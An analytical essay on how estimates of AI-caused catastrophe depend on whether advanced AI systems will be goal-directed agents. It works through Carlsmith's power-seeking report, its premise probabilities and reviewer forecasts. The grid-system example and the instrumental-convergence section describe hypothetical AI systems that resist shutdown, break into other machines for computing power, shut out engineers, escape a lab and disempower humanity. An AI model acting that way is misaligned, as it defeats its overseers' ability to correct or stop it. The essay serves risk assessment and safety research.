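# How estimates of AI catastrophe depend on whether advanced AI systems will be agents

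## What is the agency premise, and how can its weight in an estimate be measured?

Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published many estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. The estimates range from well below 1% to above 50%. Much of the argument about them concerns how hard advanced AI will be to control, but many of them also depend on what sort of AI systems people will build in the first place.

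One kind of AI system answers questions when asked and does nothing in between. Another works for weeks towards a goal, such as making a company grow, and has enough information about its own situation to infer that the goal would go unmet if somebody switched it off. Both might be brilliant, but only the system pursuing a goal has a reason to interfere with somebody trying to switch it off.

The agency premise is the claim that people will build and deploy capable AI systems that plan towards goals and understand how power works in the world. If it is false, the best-known argument for AI catastrophe fails. Some risk would remain, because people could do a great deal of damage with a system that only answers questions. An estimate therefore combines two risks, one for a world with such agents and one for a world without them. The weight of the premise depends on how much the two risks differ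 and how likely each world is.

### What makes a system an agent in the relevant sense

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the premise an exact form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith's "APS systems" have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when someone does them very well. Scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy are the sort of thing Carlsmith has in mind.
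- *Agentic planning*: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over humans and the environment would bring about.

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the game, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model can write an excellent business plan without planning in this sense, so long as it isn't choosing its words to achieve an objective.

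In other ways, the definition is looser than it sounds. It does not require a system to maximise a formula, plan at every moment or have a robot body. Several simple systems can meet it together even if none meets it alone. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify if it uses planning to find the answers. Many real systems are hard to classify.

Arguments about power-seeking need all three properties, as one of Carlsmith's examples shows. An AI system runs an electrical grid that its designers want to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but engineers can step in and fix the system because it is not trying to get more control or keep the control it has. Carlsmith makes the same point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up".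 For the same flaw to threaten humanity, rather than cause only an industrial accident, the system would have to recognise that extra computing power would help it route the electricity, which takes strategic awareness. It would also have to form and execute a plan for breaking into other machines or keeping the engineers out, and be good enough at this to beat people who were trying to stop it.

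The example illustrates instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a planning system with the wrong objectives will tend, by default, to have a reason to seek power. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim and as one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. A grid system could be strategically aware and have bad objectives, yet never consider plans that involve taking power.

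Agency alone is not enough for a takeover attempt. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for such an attempt into three groups: the system's capacity to plan, the content of its goals and the incentives it faces. In the later essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Stolen computing power might help in principle, but the system has no time to steal and use it. A system with five years to make a company grow doesn't face that time limit. The agency premise therefore makes a route to catastrophe possible but doesn't establish how likely any system is to take it. Carlsmith also judges in that essay that existing AI agents satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation.

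### Where the doubt came from

Early writing on AI risk mostly assumed that advanced AI systems would be agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential complaint about this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his assessment of a charity that worked on AI risk. He found almost nothing in the charity's public writing on why advanced AI should work only as an agent.

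Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If the user dislikes the route, the program does nothing to enforce it. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The tool then reports the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Since practically all software can run in the reporting mode, Karnofsky thought that people should picture advanced AI this way by default, and that such a system would be extremely useful and much safer.

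The difference comes down to one step, execution, so even if one programmer leaves it out, another can put it in. Karnofsky had heard the objection that teams racing for power would choose to build agents. He replied that people so reckless would ignore safety theory anyway, so the right response was security measures to stop them. This is a fair reply to the charity, whose work was safety theory, but it does much less to show that agents are unlikely.

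K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out a fuller alternative, in which AI research gradually automates itself and produces an ever wider range of services. Each service performs a bounded task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. The collection as a whole has general intelligence, and no single machine needs to have it. In this model, agents are one class of product. An open-ended, self-directed agent would add little, because the services already do the work. If somebody built one anyway, very capable systems for monitoring and managing it would already exist.

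Drexler still sees risks in such a world. Services could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

### Which catastrophe, and what kind of estimate

The word "catastrophe" covers several outcomes, and estimates that look comparable often refer to different ones. Extinction is the narrowest. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, defines it as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. That definition doesn't mention agents. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future for good, though they may still be alive. An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's long-term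 potential. Extinction qualifies, and Carlsmith argues that unintended disempowerment by AI systems would too, though he allows that someone optimistic about what those systems would do with the future could disagree.

Other estimates define catastrophe by a death toll. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a forecasting tournament that asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophic" risk. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

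These outcomes overlap only partly. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would pass the death-toll threshold but might leave the long-term future intact. An AI takeover could damage the long-term future without passing that threshold. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction "seems unlikely". Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) roughly estimates from historical comparisons that the expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than the odds of extinction, with existential risk somewhere between them.

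Estimates can depend more on which outcome is being forecast than on who is forecasting it. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group and a sceptical group gave forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 that were roughly 20 percentage points apart. When asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years (major population decline, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction), the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

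The weight of agency also depends on which outcome is being estimated. It's hard to picture AI systems permanently holding power over humanity unless they plan and act to keep it, but mass death might need only a capable tool and a person who wants to use it. A figure for how much agency matters to disempowerment is therefore weak evidence of how much it matters to a 10% death toll.

One way to reach an estimate is *decomposition*, which splits an argument into premises, gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this with six premises. Readers can see what its author, Carlsmith, thinks about agency, but the product covers only cases where every premise is true. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a lower bound, and notes that a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still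 seek power. Decomposition may also make estimates too low, because people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and each extra premise lowers the product further.

A *direct estimate* is a single probability for the whole outcome. It combines every route to catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much agency contributes. A forecaster who says 5% may be certain that agents are coming but think they pose little danger, or may doubt that they are coming but think they would be very dangerous. Carlsmith notes that forecasting the conclusion directly can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong. *Survey answers* are usually direct estimates too, but researchers collect them from large groups of people who may have spent little time on the question, so the wording matters a great deal.

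### The formula

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence, treats agency as a parameter in its own right, just as other work does with the date at which advanced AI arrives. The law of total probability gives an exact way of doing so:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

C is the catastrophe the estimate is about, occurring by some fixed date, and A is the agency premise. P(C) is the overall probability of catastrophe. P(A) is the probability that the premise is true, and P(not A) is the probability that it is false, which equals 1 − P(A). P(C|A) is the probability of catastrophe if people build and deploy such agents, and P(C|not A) is the probability if they do not.

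Some invented numbers will show how it works. Let P(A) be 60%, and let the risk be 10% with agents and 2% without them:

P(C) = 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.0% + 0.8% = 6.8%

The 2% covers routes to catastrophe that don't require AI agents. AI Impacts, a research project, has compiled ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and they differ on whether the AI must be an agent. The argument from "competent non-aligned agents" starts with the agency premise. The argument from "catastrophic tools" doesn't need it, because AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and puts them in the hands of more people, who use them to cause the catastrophe. "Human non-alignment" is the worry that AI will give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. AI Impacts also lists replies, including that technologies bad enough to cause extinction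 may not be feasible soon. A reader persuaded by that reply has reason to put the figure below 2%.

The older doubts about agents fit into the same formula. Karnofsky's case for tools mainly supports a lower P(A). Drexler's model, if it is right, lowers P(A), and it also lowers P(C|A) because any agents that do appear would face a better-defended world. His warning about bad actors is a reason to keep P(C|not A) above zero.

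### Three measures of weight

If the agency premise became certain, the total would rise from 6.8% to 10%, a factor of about 1.47. This factor is P(C|A) ÷ P(C). It can't be larger than 1 ÷ P(A), or 1.67 when P(A) is 60%, because the total can't be smaller than P(A) × P(C|A). So if someone gives the agency premise 60% and still arrives at a very small overall risk, the risk must be small mostly because of other parts of the estimate.

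Another measure is the share of the total risk that arises in worlds where the premise holds. Here that is 6.0 of the 6.8 points, or 88%. By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that the premise was true, given that a catastrophe has happened. The natural comparison is with P(A), here 60%, rather than zero, because 60% of the risk would arise in worlds with agents even if agents made no difference to it.

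The remaining measure is the slope, P(C|A) − P(C|not A), which is 8 percentage points in the example. Rearranging the formula shows what it does:

P(C) = P(C|not A) + P(A) × [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)]

Each ten-point increase in P(A) adds 0.8 points to the total, so at P(A) = 70% the total is 7.6%. When the two risks are equal, the slope is zero and P(A) doesn't affect the total, so two people could disagree completely about whether agents are coming and still agree on the overall risk.

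These measures can give very different impressions of the same estimate, as a few more invented cases show.

| P(A) | Risk with agents | Risk without agents | Total | Factor if A is certain | Share arising where A holds | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% | 1.47 | 88% | 8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.57 | 36% | 8 points |
| 95% | 10% | 2% | 9.6% | 1.04 | 99% | 8 points |
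| 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 60% | 0 points |

In the case where P(A) is 95%, almost all of the risk lies in worlds with agents, yet doubt about whether AI systems will be agents hardly lowers the total risk. Quoting only one of these facts will mislead people.

Forecasting researchers use a related measure called "value of information". McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, how likely AI-caused extinction would be if a given event happened and if it did not. They then ranked the events by value of information, which depends on both how far the answer would move a forecast and how likely the event is, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. A simplified version works for the agency premise. With P(A) at 60%, learning whether A is true would raise the total by 3.2 points or lower it by 4.8, for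 a probability-weighted average change of 3.84 points. With P(A) at 95%, the average change is only 0.76 points, because A is already nearly certain.

The reasoning so far holds the two conditional risks fixed while P(A) changes, but real evidence about P(A) usually affects those risks too. If companies deploy millions of agents, that pushes P(A) towards 100%, and the agents' behavior is also evidence about P(C|A). It is a reason to lower P(C|A) if they mostly do what people ask, and to raise it if they lie and steal computing power.

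### Risk with agents and risk from agents

P(C|A) is the probability of a catastrophe in a world that has agents, whether or not the agents cause it. For example, someone could use a specialised AI tool to design a pathogen in a world where millions of agents behave well. The 88% share therefore includes some risk that agents would not cause.

The two can be separated by splitting the 10% risk in the example by cause. If each catastrophe has one main cause, 7 of the 10 points might come from misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with AI systems' objectives lead them to gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend. The other 3 points would come from other routes. Multiplying by the 60% chance that agents exist turns these into 4.2 and 1.8 points of the total. Worlds without agents contribute 0.8 points, as before. Agents then cause 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or about 62%. The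 residual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe by routes that do not need the agency premise, is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 points. Counting only worlds without agents would give 0.8 points and miss more than two-thirds of the residual risk.

For the same reason, a government cannot use the slope to estimate how much a ban on agents would improve safety. If people build agents, AI is probably also advancing quickly and developers are probably competing hard. Both conditions could make misuse more likely whether or not an agent is involved, so they may account for some of the 8-point gap, and a ban on agents alone would not remove that part. A ban could also remove protection if some of the agents would have helped catch the person with the pathogen.

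## How does Carlsmith's report use the premise, and how far does it lower the figure?

Carlsmith gives a separate number for each step of his argument, which makes it possible to measure how much the agency premise contributes. The six premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. These are his 2021 numbers, with the wording slightly simplified:

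1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
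5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He picked 2070 because many readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims come true. The argument doesn't depend on that date, and he says that a later one would give a higher figure. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new numbers for the individual premises, so any calculation about agency has to start from the 2021 ones.

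### Where agency enters the argument

The 65% for Premise 1 is the probability that it becomes feasible to build a system with all three APS properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Doubts about how capable AI will become and about whether capable AI can be agentic both lower this probability.

Premise 2 assumes that people can build APS systems. It is uncertain whether they will have strong reasons to, because other kinds of AI system might do the same jobs. Carlsmith's probability for this premise is the closest the argument comes to a figure for agency alone.

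"Incentives" covers more than demand for agents, though. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood. Carlsmith would then say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fire-resistant one. Similarly, developers could have strong incentives to build APS systems just because such systems were the cheapest way to get something else people wanted, even if nobody wanted a system that understands power.

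Deployment is harder to find in the premises. In the introduction to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, premise 2 refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but the version to which Carlsmith assigns a probability mentions only building them. Premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. Premise 4 is the first in which APS systems are in use, but it also requires them to seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage.

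A strong incentive to build something doesn't guarantee that anyone will release it. A company that can't stop its house-cleaning robots from killing cats will probably have trouble selling them. Carlsmith also mentions the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which led to about $20 billion in direct costs. He worries more about a system that does well in every test, is very valuable, and would still seek power in some situation that the tests missed. Competition would make it harder to hold such a system back. As more groups learned to build one, it would become more likely that at least one of them was careless. Carlsmith includes all of this in his estimates for premises 3 and 4 and doesn't give any of it a separate number. Those estimates also reflect his views on how hard the technical problem is and how well the world would respond to early accidents.

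So Carlsmith's report gives no single probability that agents will be built and deployed, but its numbers put that probability between 13.5% and 65%. It must be at least 13.5%, the product of the probabilities of the first four premises, because premise 4 can be true only if somebody has deployed APS systems. It can't be more than 65%, the probability that building them will be feasible, because nobody can deploy a system that nobody can build. The product for the first two premises, 52%, is the probability that APS systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them, not the probability that people will build and deploy them.

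### The case for strong incentives

Carlsmith has three arguments for the 80%, and he puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar setting where there is little room for trial and error. Running a scientific experiment, selling a product and winning an election all involve such settings, as do many of the smaller tasks within them, such as gathering information and allocating resources. Strategic awareness helps for similar reasons, since a system that works on business or military strategy has to know who holds power and what they might do with it.

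The argument also applies to systems that only give advice, like the tools Karnofsky had in mind. To predict an event or answer a hard question, a system may need to plan which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to follow. People also often want something other than advice. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who uses Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps to argue that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route.

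Splitting the work among several systems doesn't necessarily avoid agency either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, another predicts each plan's effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks. None of these systems is trying to make the company rich, but the combination plans towards that goal and would count as an APS system. People could do some of the steps as a useful check, but as the machines got faster, the people would slow the process down and companies would be under pressure to replace them.

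Much of the evidence for usefulness is that humans plan when they do these tasks. Carlsmith is wary of this evidence because he thinks claims of the form "humans do this task with that ability, so AI will need the ability too" have quite a poor track record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on, which people might have expected driving to require. Carlsmith was also unsure whether the AI systems that wrote complex code and played the video game StarCraft were planning in the relevant sense, although both tasks seem to need high-level planning.

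These cases are a good reason not to be confident about any one task. They weaken the argument as a whole less, because it only requires that enough valuable tasks go better with planning. Running a company for five years is a more plausible example of such a task than driving a car.

The second argument is that, given the techniques developers have, training an agent may be the most efficient way to automate a task even if the task doesn't need one. Many useful tasks have very little training data, so developers may prefer to train one system that learns new tasks quickly and then adapt it to each job. They might get such a system by training agents in simulated worlds where they have to deal with each other. Carlsmith adds that training on huge amounts of internet text seems a bad way to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic situation.

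That last point is the strongest part of the second argument because it rests on something developers were already doing in 2021, while the rest was more speculative. Carlsmith cites GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as a possible example of general training followed by adaptation to specific tasks. But he leaves open whether a system like GPT-3 plans, so the example supports the claim about general training better than the claim about agents.

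The third argument is that agency may arise as a by-product. A developer might train a system only to predict text and unknowingly produce one that plans internally because planning improves its predictions. A system might also work out strategically important facts from information that looked harmless. Or several simple systems might interact in unforeseen ways and start behaving like an agent, which Drexler also worried about.

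This argument depends heavily on the first. Training would produce planning by accident mainly because planning is useful, and Carlsmith says the two seem correlated. If planning turned out not to be useful, the by-product argument would be much weaker too, so the three arguments aren't independent reasons that add up. The argument from available techniques could best stand on its own. Carlsmith says he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" to learn that APS systems aren't uniquely useful.

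### The case against them

Carlsmith also lists several reasons to expect an automated economy to rely on other kinds of system, drawing on unpublished work by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and the same may be true of most important tasks. Specialised systems may need less of both. Developers might avoid APS systems because they are dangerous or because they might deserve moral concern. The AI systems of 2021 also lacked at least one of the APS properties, which might have been a clue about what would be profitable later.

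These reasons aren't equally good. Danger and moral concern would restrain only the developers who took them seriously, as Carlsmith points out. The clue from 2021 was weak even then, since people may simply not have known how to build APS systems. It is also the reason that later events could most easily undermine, and Carlsmith has since judged that existing AI agents satisfy many of the conditions on agency.

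Specialisation is a more serious consideration, since human economies rely on it and specialised tools usually do their one job better. But it has drawbacks. A factory owner who changes products would rather not buy new robots each time. Somebody with separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel has to coordinate them, and a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act like one general agent. A specialised system can also be an APS system if it plans and understands power within its speciality.

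Carlsmith explains the 20% mainly by the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful. Collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, might do the work instead. A collection of specialised systems would make premise 2 false only if the collection as a whole, and not just each part, fell short of the APS definition.

Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy whether or not premise 2 is true, but if it is false, they are "basically the only game in town". The 20% is therefore the probability of quite an extreme world. Someone who expects most AI systems to be simple tools, with some powerful agents among them, does not disagree with premise 2.

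Some critics think even 20% doubt is far too much. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity that Karnofsky assessed in 2012, mocked the estimate for including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter, whose own estimate was about 90%, replied that this misdescribes the premise, since strong incentives require more than someone trying, and an APS system is more than an agentic one. A third offered to bet against even that figure, and suggested spending of more than $1 billion a year as a reasonable test of strong incentives.

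The reply is right about the wording, but the offer of a bet exposes a weakness, because Carlsmith never says how strong an incentive has to be to count as strong. A reader who has a billion dollars a year in mind should probably go well above 80%, while a reader who imagines APS systems taking over most of the economy might reasonably stay at 80% or go lower. The choice has little effect on the total, since raising premise 2 to 90% would bring the 5.1% to 5.8%.

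### How much the premise lowers the total

The table shows what each premise does to the estimate. Carlsmith supplied the probabilities, and the other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
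| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 30.9% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% | 30.9% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

If premise 2 were certain, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%, a factor of 1.25. If premises 1 and 2 were both certain, it would be 9.9%, a factor of 1.92.

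The last column needs some explanation. Simple subtraction is no use for comparing premises that multiply, because the answer depends on the order. Premise 2 takes 13 points off the running product when it comes second (from 65% to 52%), but it would take off only 1.3 points if it came last (from 6.4% to 5.1%). Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition. The share for premise 2 is

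ln 0.80 ÷ ln 0.0514 = (−0.223) ÷ (−2.969) = 7.5%

and it is the same in any order. Premises 1 and 2 together supply about 22% of the reduction from certainty to 5.1%. Premises 3 and 5, on how hard alignment is and whether the damage would grow into a takeover, supply about 62%. Most of Carlsmith's optimism in 2021 was about what would happen in a world that already had strong incentives to build APS systems.

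A reader who doubts premise 2 more than Carlsmith does could still reach a much lower total. Each ten-point change in the premise moves the total by 0.64 percentage points, and from 80% the premise can fall much further than it can rise. A reader who accepted all the other numbers would need to put premise 2 below about 16% to get the total under 1%.

It would also be a mistake to say that agency accounts for exactly 22% of the reduction, because much of premise 1 has nothing to do with agency. The 65% can be written as the probability that sufficiently capable AI becomes feasible, multiplied by the probability that it can also plan and be strategically aware. Carlsmith doesn't give either factor, and many pairs of numbers fit:

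| Capable AI is feasible | It can also be agentic | Total if agency were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 81% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 65% | 9.9% |

The last column treats both the agentic part of premise 1 and the whole of premise 2 as certain. For someone who doubts that advanced AI will be agentic but keeps Carlsmith's doubts about capability unchanged, his numbers only place the answer between 6.4% and 9.9%.

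His reasons suggest the lower end. He bases the 65% on forecasts of how capable AI will become or how much work it will automate. These include a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65%, and a survey of experts on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Carlsmith also counts several game-playing programs that already existed, such as DeepMind's MuZero, as agentic planners. He doesn't seem to have worried that planning itself might prove impossible to build.

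Premise 4 also includes part of the agency premise. If all the doubt in premise 4 were about deployment, making deployment certain as well would raise the total from 9.9% to 15.2%. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably well below it, because Carlsmith's reasons for the 35% doubt include limits on what the systems can do and the chance that earlier, smaller failures will have prompted a response. A good response might keep APS systems off the market, but it might equally mean better control of the ones in use.

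These calculations also simplify by holding the later premises fixed. Carlsmith says he puts premise 4 as high as 65% partly because the incentives in premise 2 would tempt some people to deploy risky systems. Evidence that APS systems are enormously profitable would therefore raise the probability of premise 4 as well as premise 2. In one of his shorter versions of the argument, which doesn't assume strong incentives, the counterpart of premise 3 drops from 40% to 35%. If the case for building agents became overwhelming, the total could therefore exceed 6.4%.

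The increase to more than 10% in 2022 probably had little to do with agency. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the product would be only 9.9%, so Carlsmith must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, unless he also came to expect more risk from scenarios outside the six premises. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why he changed his mind. He had put 65% on "relevantly advanced and agentic AI systems being developed by 2070" (a looser reading of premise 1, which is only that such systems become feasible). Together with his earlier 5% estimate, this implied that if he saw such systems, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he tried to imagine facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

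If the 65% probability that APS systems become feasible is unchanged, a total risk of more than 10% implies a risk of more than 15% once they are feasible, up from about 8%. That increase is much larger than any change to premise 2 could have produced.

### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith would add "maybe a percentage point or two" to the product for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the six premises, though he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives three examples. An APS system might escape from a laboratory even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power.

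This adjustment of one or two points is about as large as the effect of making premise 2 certain, which adds 1.3 points. Two of Carlsmith's three examples involve APS systems that appear even though the incentives to build them are not strong. Only the third concerns weakly agentic systems, and he doesn't say how much of the adjustment belongs to it, so the adjustment can't be read as his estimate of the risk without agents.

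Carlsmith gives no estimate for two other kinds of catastrophe. In one, AI gives power to the wrong people, or to people who use it badly. He sets this kind aside because his subject is systems that people lose control of. In the other, AI systems with faulty objectives bring about an existential catastrophe without seeking power. He worries less about this kind because people can step in, as they can with the faulty electrical grid.

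So the report gives no value for P(C|not A) in the formula that splits the total risk into worlds with and without agents. All of the 5.1% lies in worlds where the agency premise is true, but only because Carlsmith built the calculation that way. It doesn't follow that AI would be safe if nobody built agents, and he doesn't claim that it does.

The number is also very uncertain. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes superforecasters whose estimates gave 1%, the bottom of that narrower range.

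Only extreme doubt about agency could by itself bring the total down to 0.1%, the low end of the full range, because premise 2 would have to fall to about 1.6%. Confidence about agency couldn't by itself raise the total to 40%, the high end. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the product of the other four would have to be about four times Carlsmith's 2021 figure.

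## Do reviewers and superforecasters who used the same premises disagree about agency?

Carlsmith's estimate depends more on how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the damage than on whether anyone would want to build agents. The same is true of most estimates by others who assigned their own probabilities to his premises. Their estimates differ widely on the overall risk but much less on the incentives to build APS systems.

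Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of a draft of his report. He published twelve in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with some replies and a short summary of each reviewer's main objections. The reviewers include the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity that Karnofsky assessed in 2012 under its earlier name. Two reviewers are anonymous. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in that form.

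Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, filled in the standard form, on which reviewers were asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely each claim was, so the answers are rough. Open Philanthropy chose which reviewers to approach, so the median of their answers is not a survey estimate of expert opinion.

The table lists the reviewers from lowest to highest overall estimate. The reviewers supplied the overall estimates and the figures for premises 1 and 2, and the other two columns are calculated from those numbers.

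| Reviewer | 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 2. Strong incentives | Premises 3 to 6 multiplied | Overall estimate | Rise if 1 and 2 were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% | 6.7-fold |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | <0.001% | – |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 4.2-fold |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 5.0-fold |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 5.0% | 2% | 2.2-fold |
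| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 21% | 2% | 12.5-fold |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 2.3-fold |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 9.9% | 5% | 1.9-fold |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 28% | 9% | 3.1-fold |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 23% | 12% | 2.1-fold |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 51% | 30% | 1.7-fold |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 63% | 65% | 1.4-fold |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | >77% | – |

If premises 1 and 2 were certain, each total would equal the product of premises 3 to 6. The last column is 1 ÷ (premise 1 × premise 2).

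Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, so the calculation uses 100%. Anonymous 2 skipped premise 3, gave only limits for several others, and may have meant 0.99% rather than 99% for premise 1. Soares did not estimate incentives separately. He gave 95% to a claim like premise 3 that assumed only feasibility, and 95% to catastrophe after that. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above 44%, the product of his estimates for the six premises.

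### How little of the disagreement concerns incentives

Eleven reviewers gave a probability for the incentives premise. Their median is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's, and the highest estimate is 4.5 times the lowest. Estimates for some other premises vary far more, although much of that spread comes from one reviewer.

| Premise | Range of exact answers | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ lowest without Thorstad |
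|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 10% to 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| 4. Great damage | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Thorstad gave the lowest exact answer on incentives, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so the ratios of 800 and 190 reflect how far he was from the other reviewers. Without him, the answers on incentives have the narrowest spread of the six premises.

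Ratios use only the two most extreme answers. A better measure uses every reviewer and, like the shares calculated for Carlsmith's own premises, works with logarithms. If p is a reviewer's probability for one premise and T is the product of all six, then

share of disagreement due to a premise = Cov(ln p, ln T) ÷ Var(ln T)

The variance, Var, measures how far apart the totals are. The covariance, Cov, measures how closely answers on the premise vary with the totals. The shares for the six premises add up to 100%. Among the ten reviewers who gave enough numbers for the calculation, incentives account for about 9% of the disagreement, feasibility for less than 1%, and the other four premises for about 90%. Without Thorstad, incentives account for about 1%, feasibility for 27%, and the other four for 72%.

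The 1% is so low because reviewers' doubts about incentives are barely related to how low their totals are. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both put incentives at 80% but arrived at totals of half a percent or less. Nanda put incentives at only 50% but arrived at 9%, nearly twice Carlsmith's figure. Thorstad's 20% is the only answer on incentives that would help much in guessing a reviewer's total.

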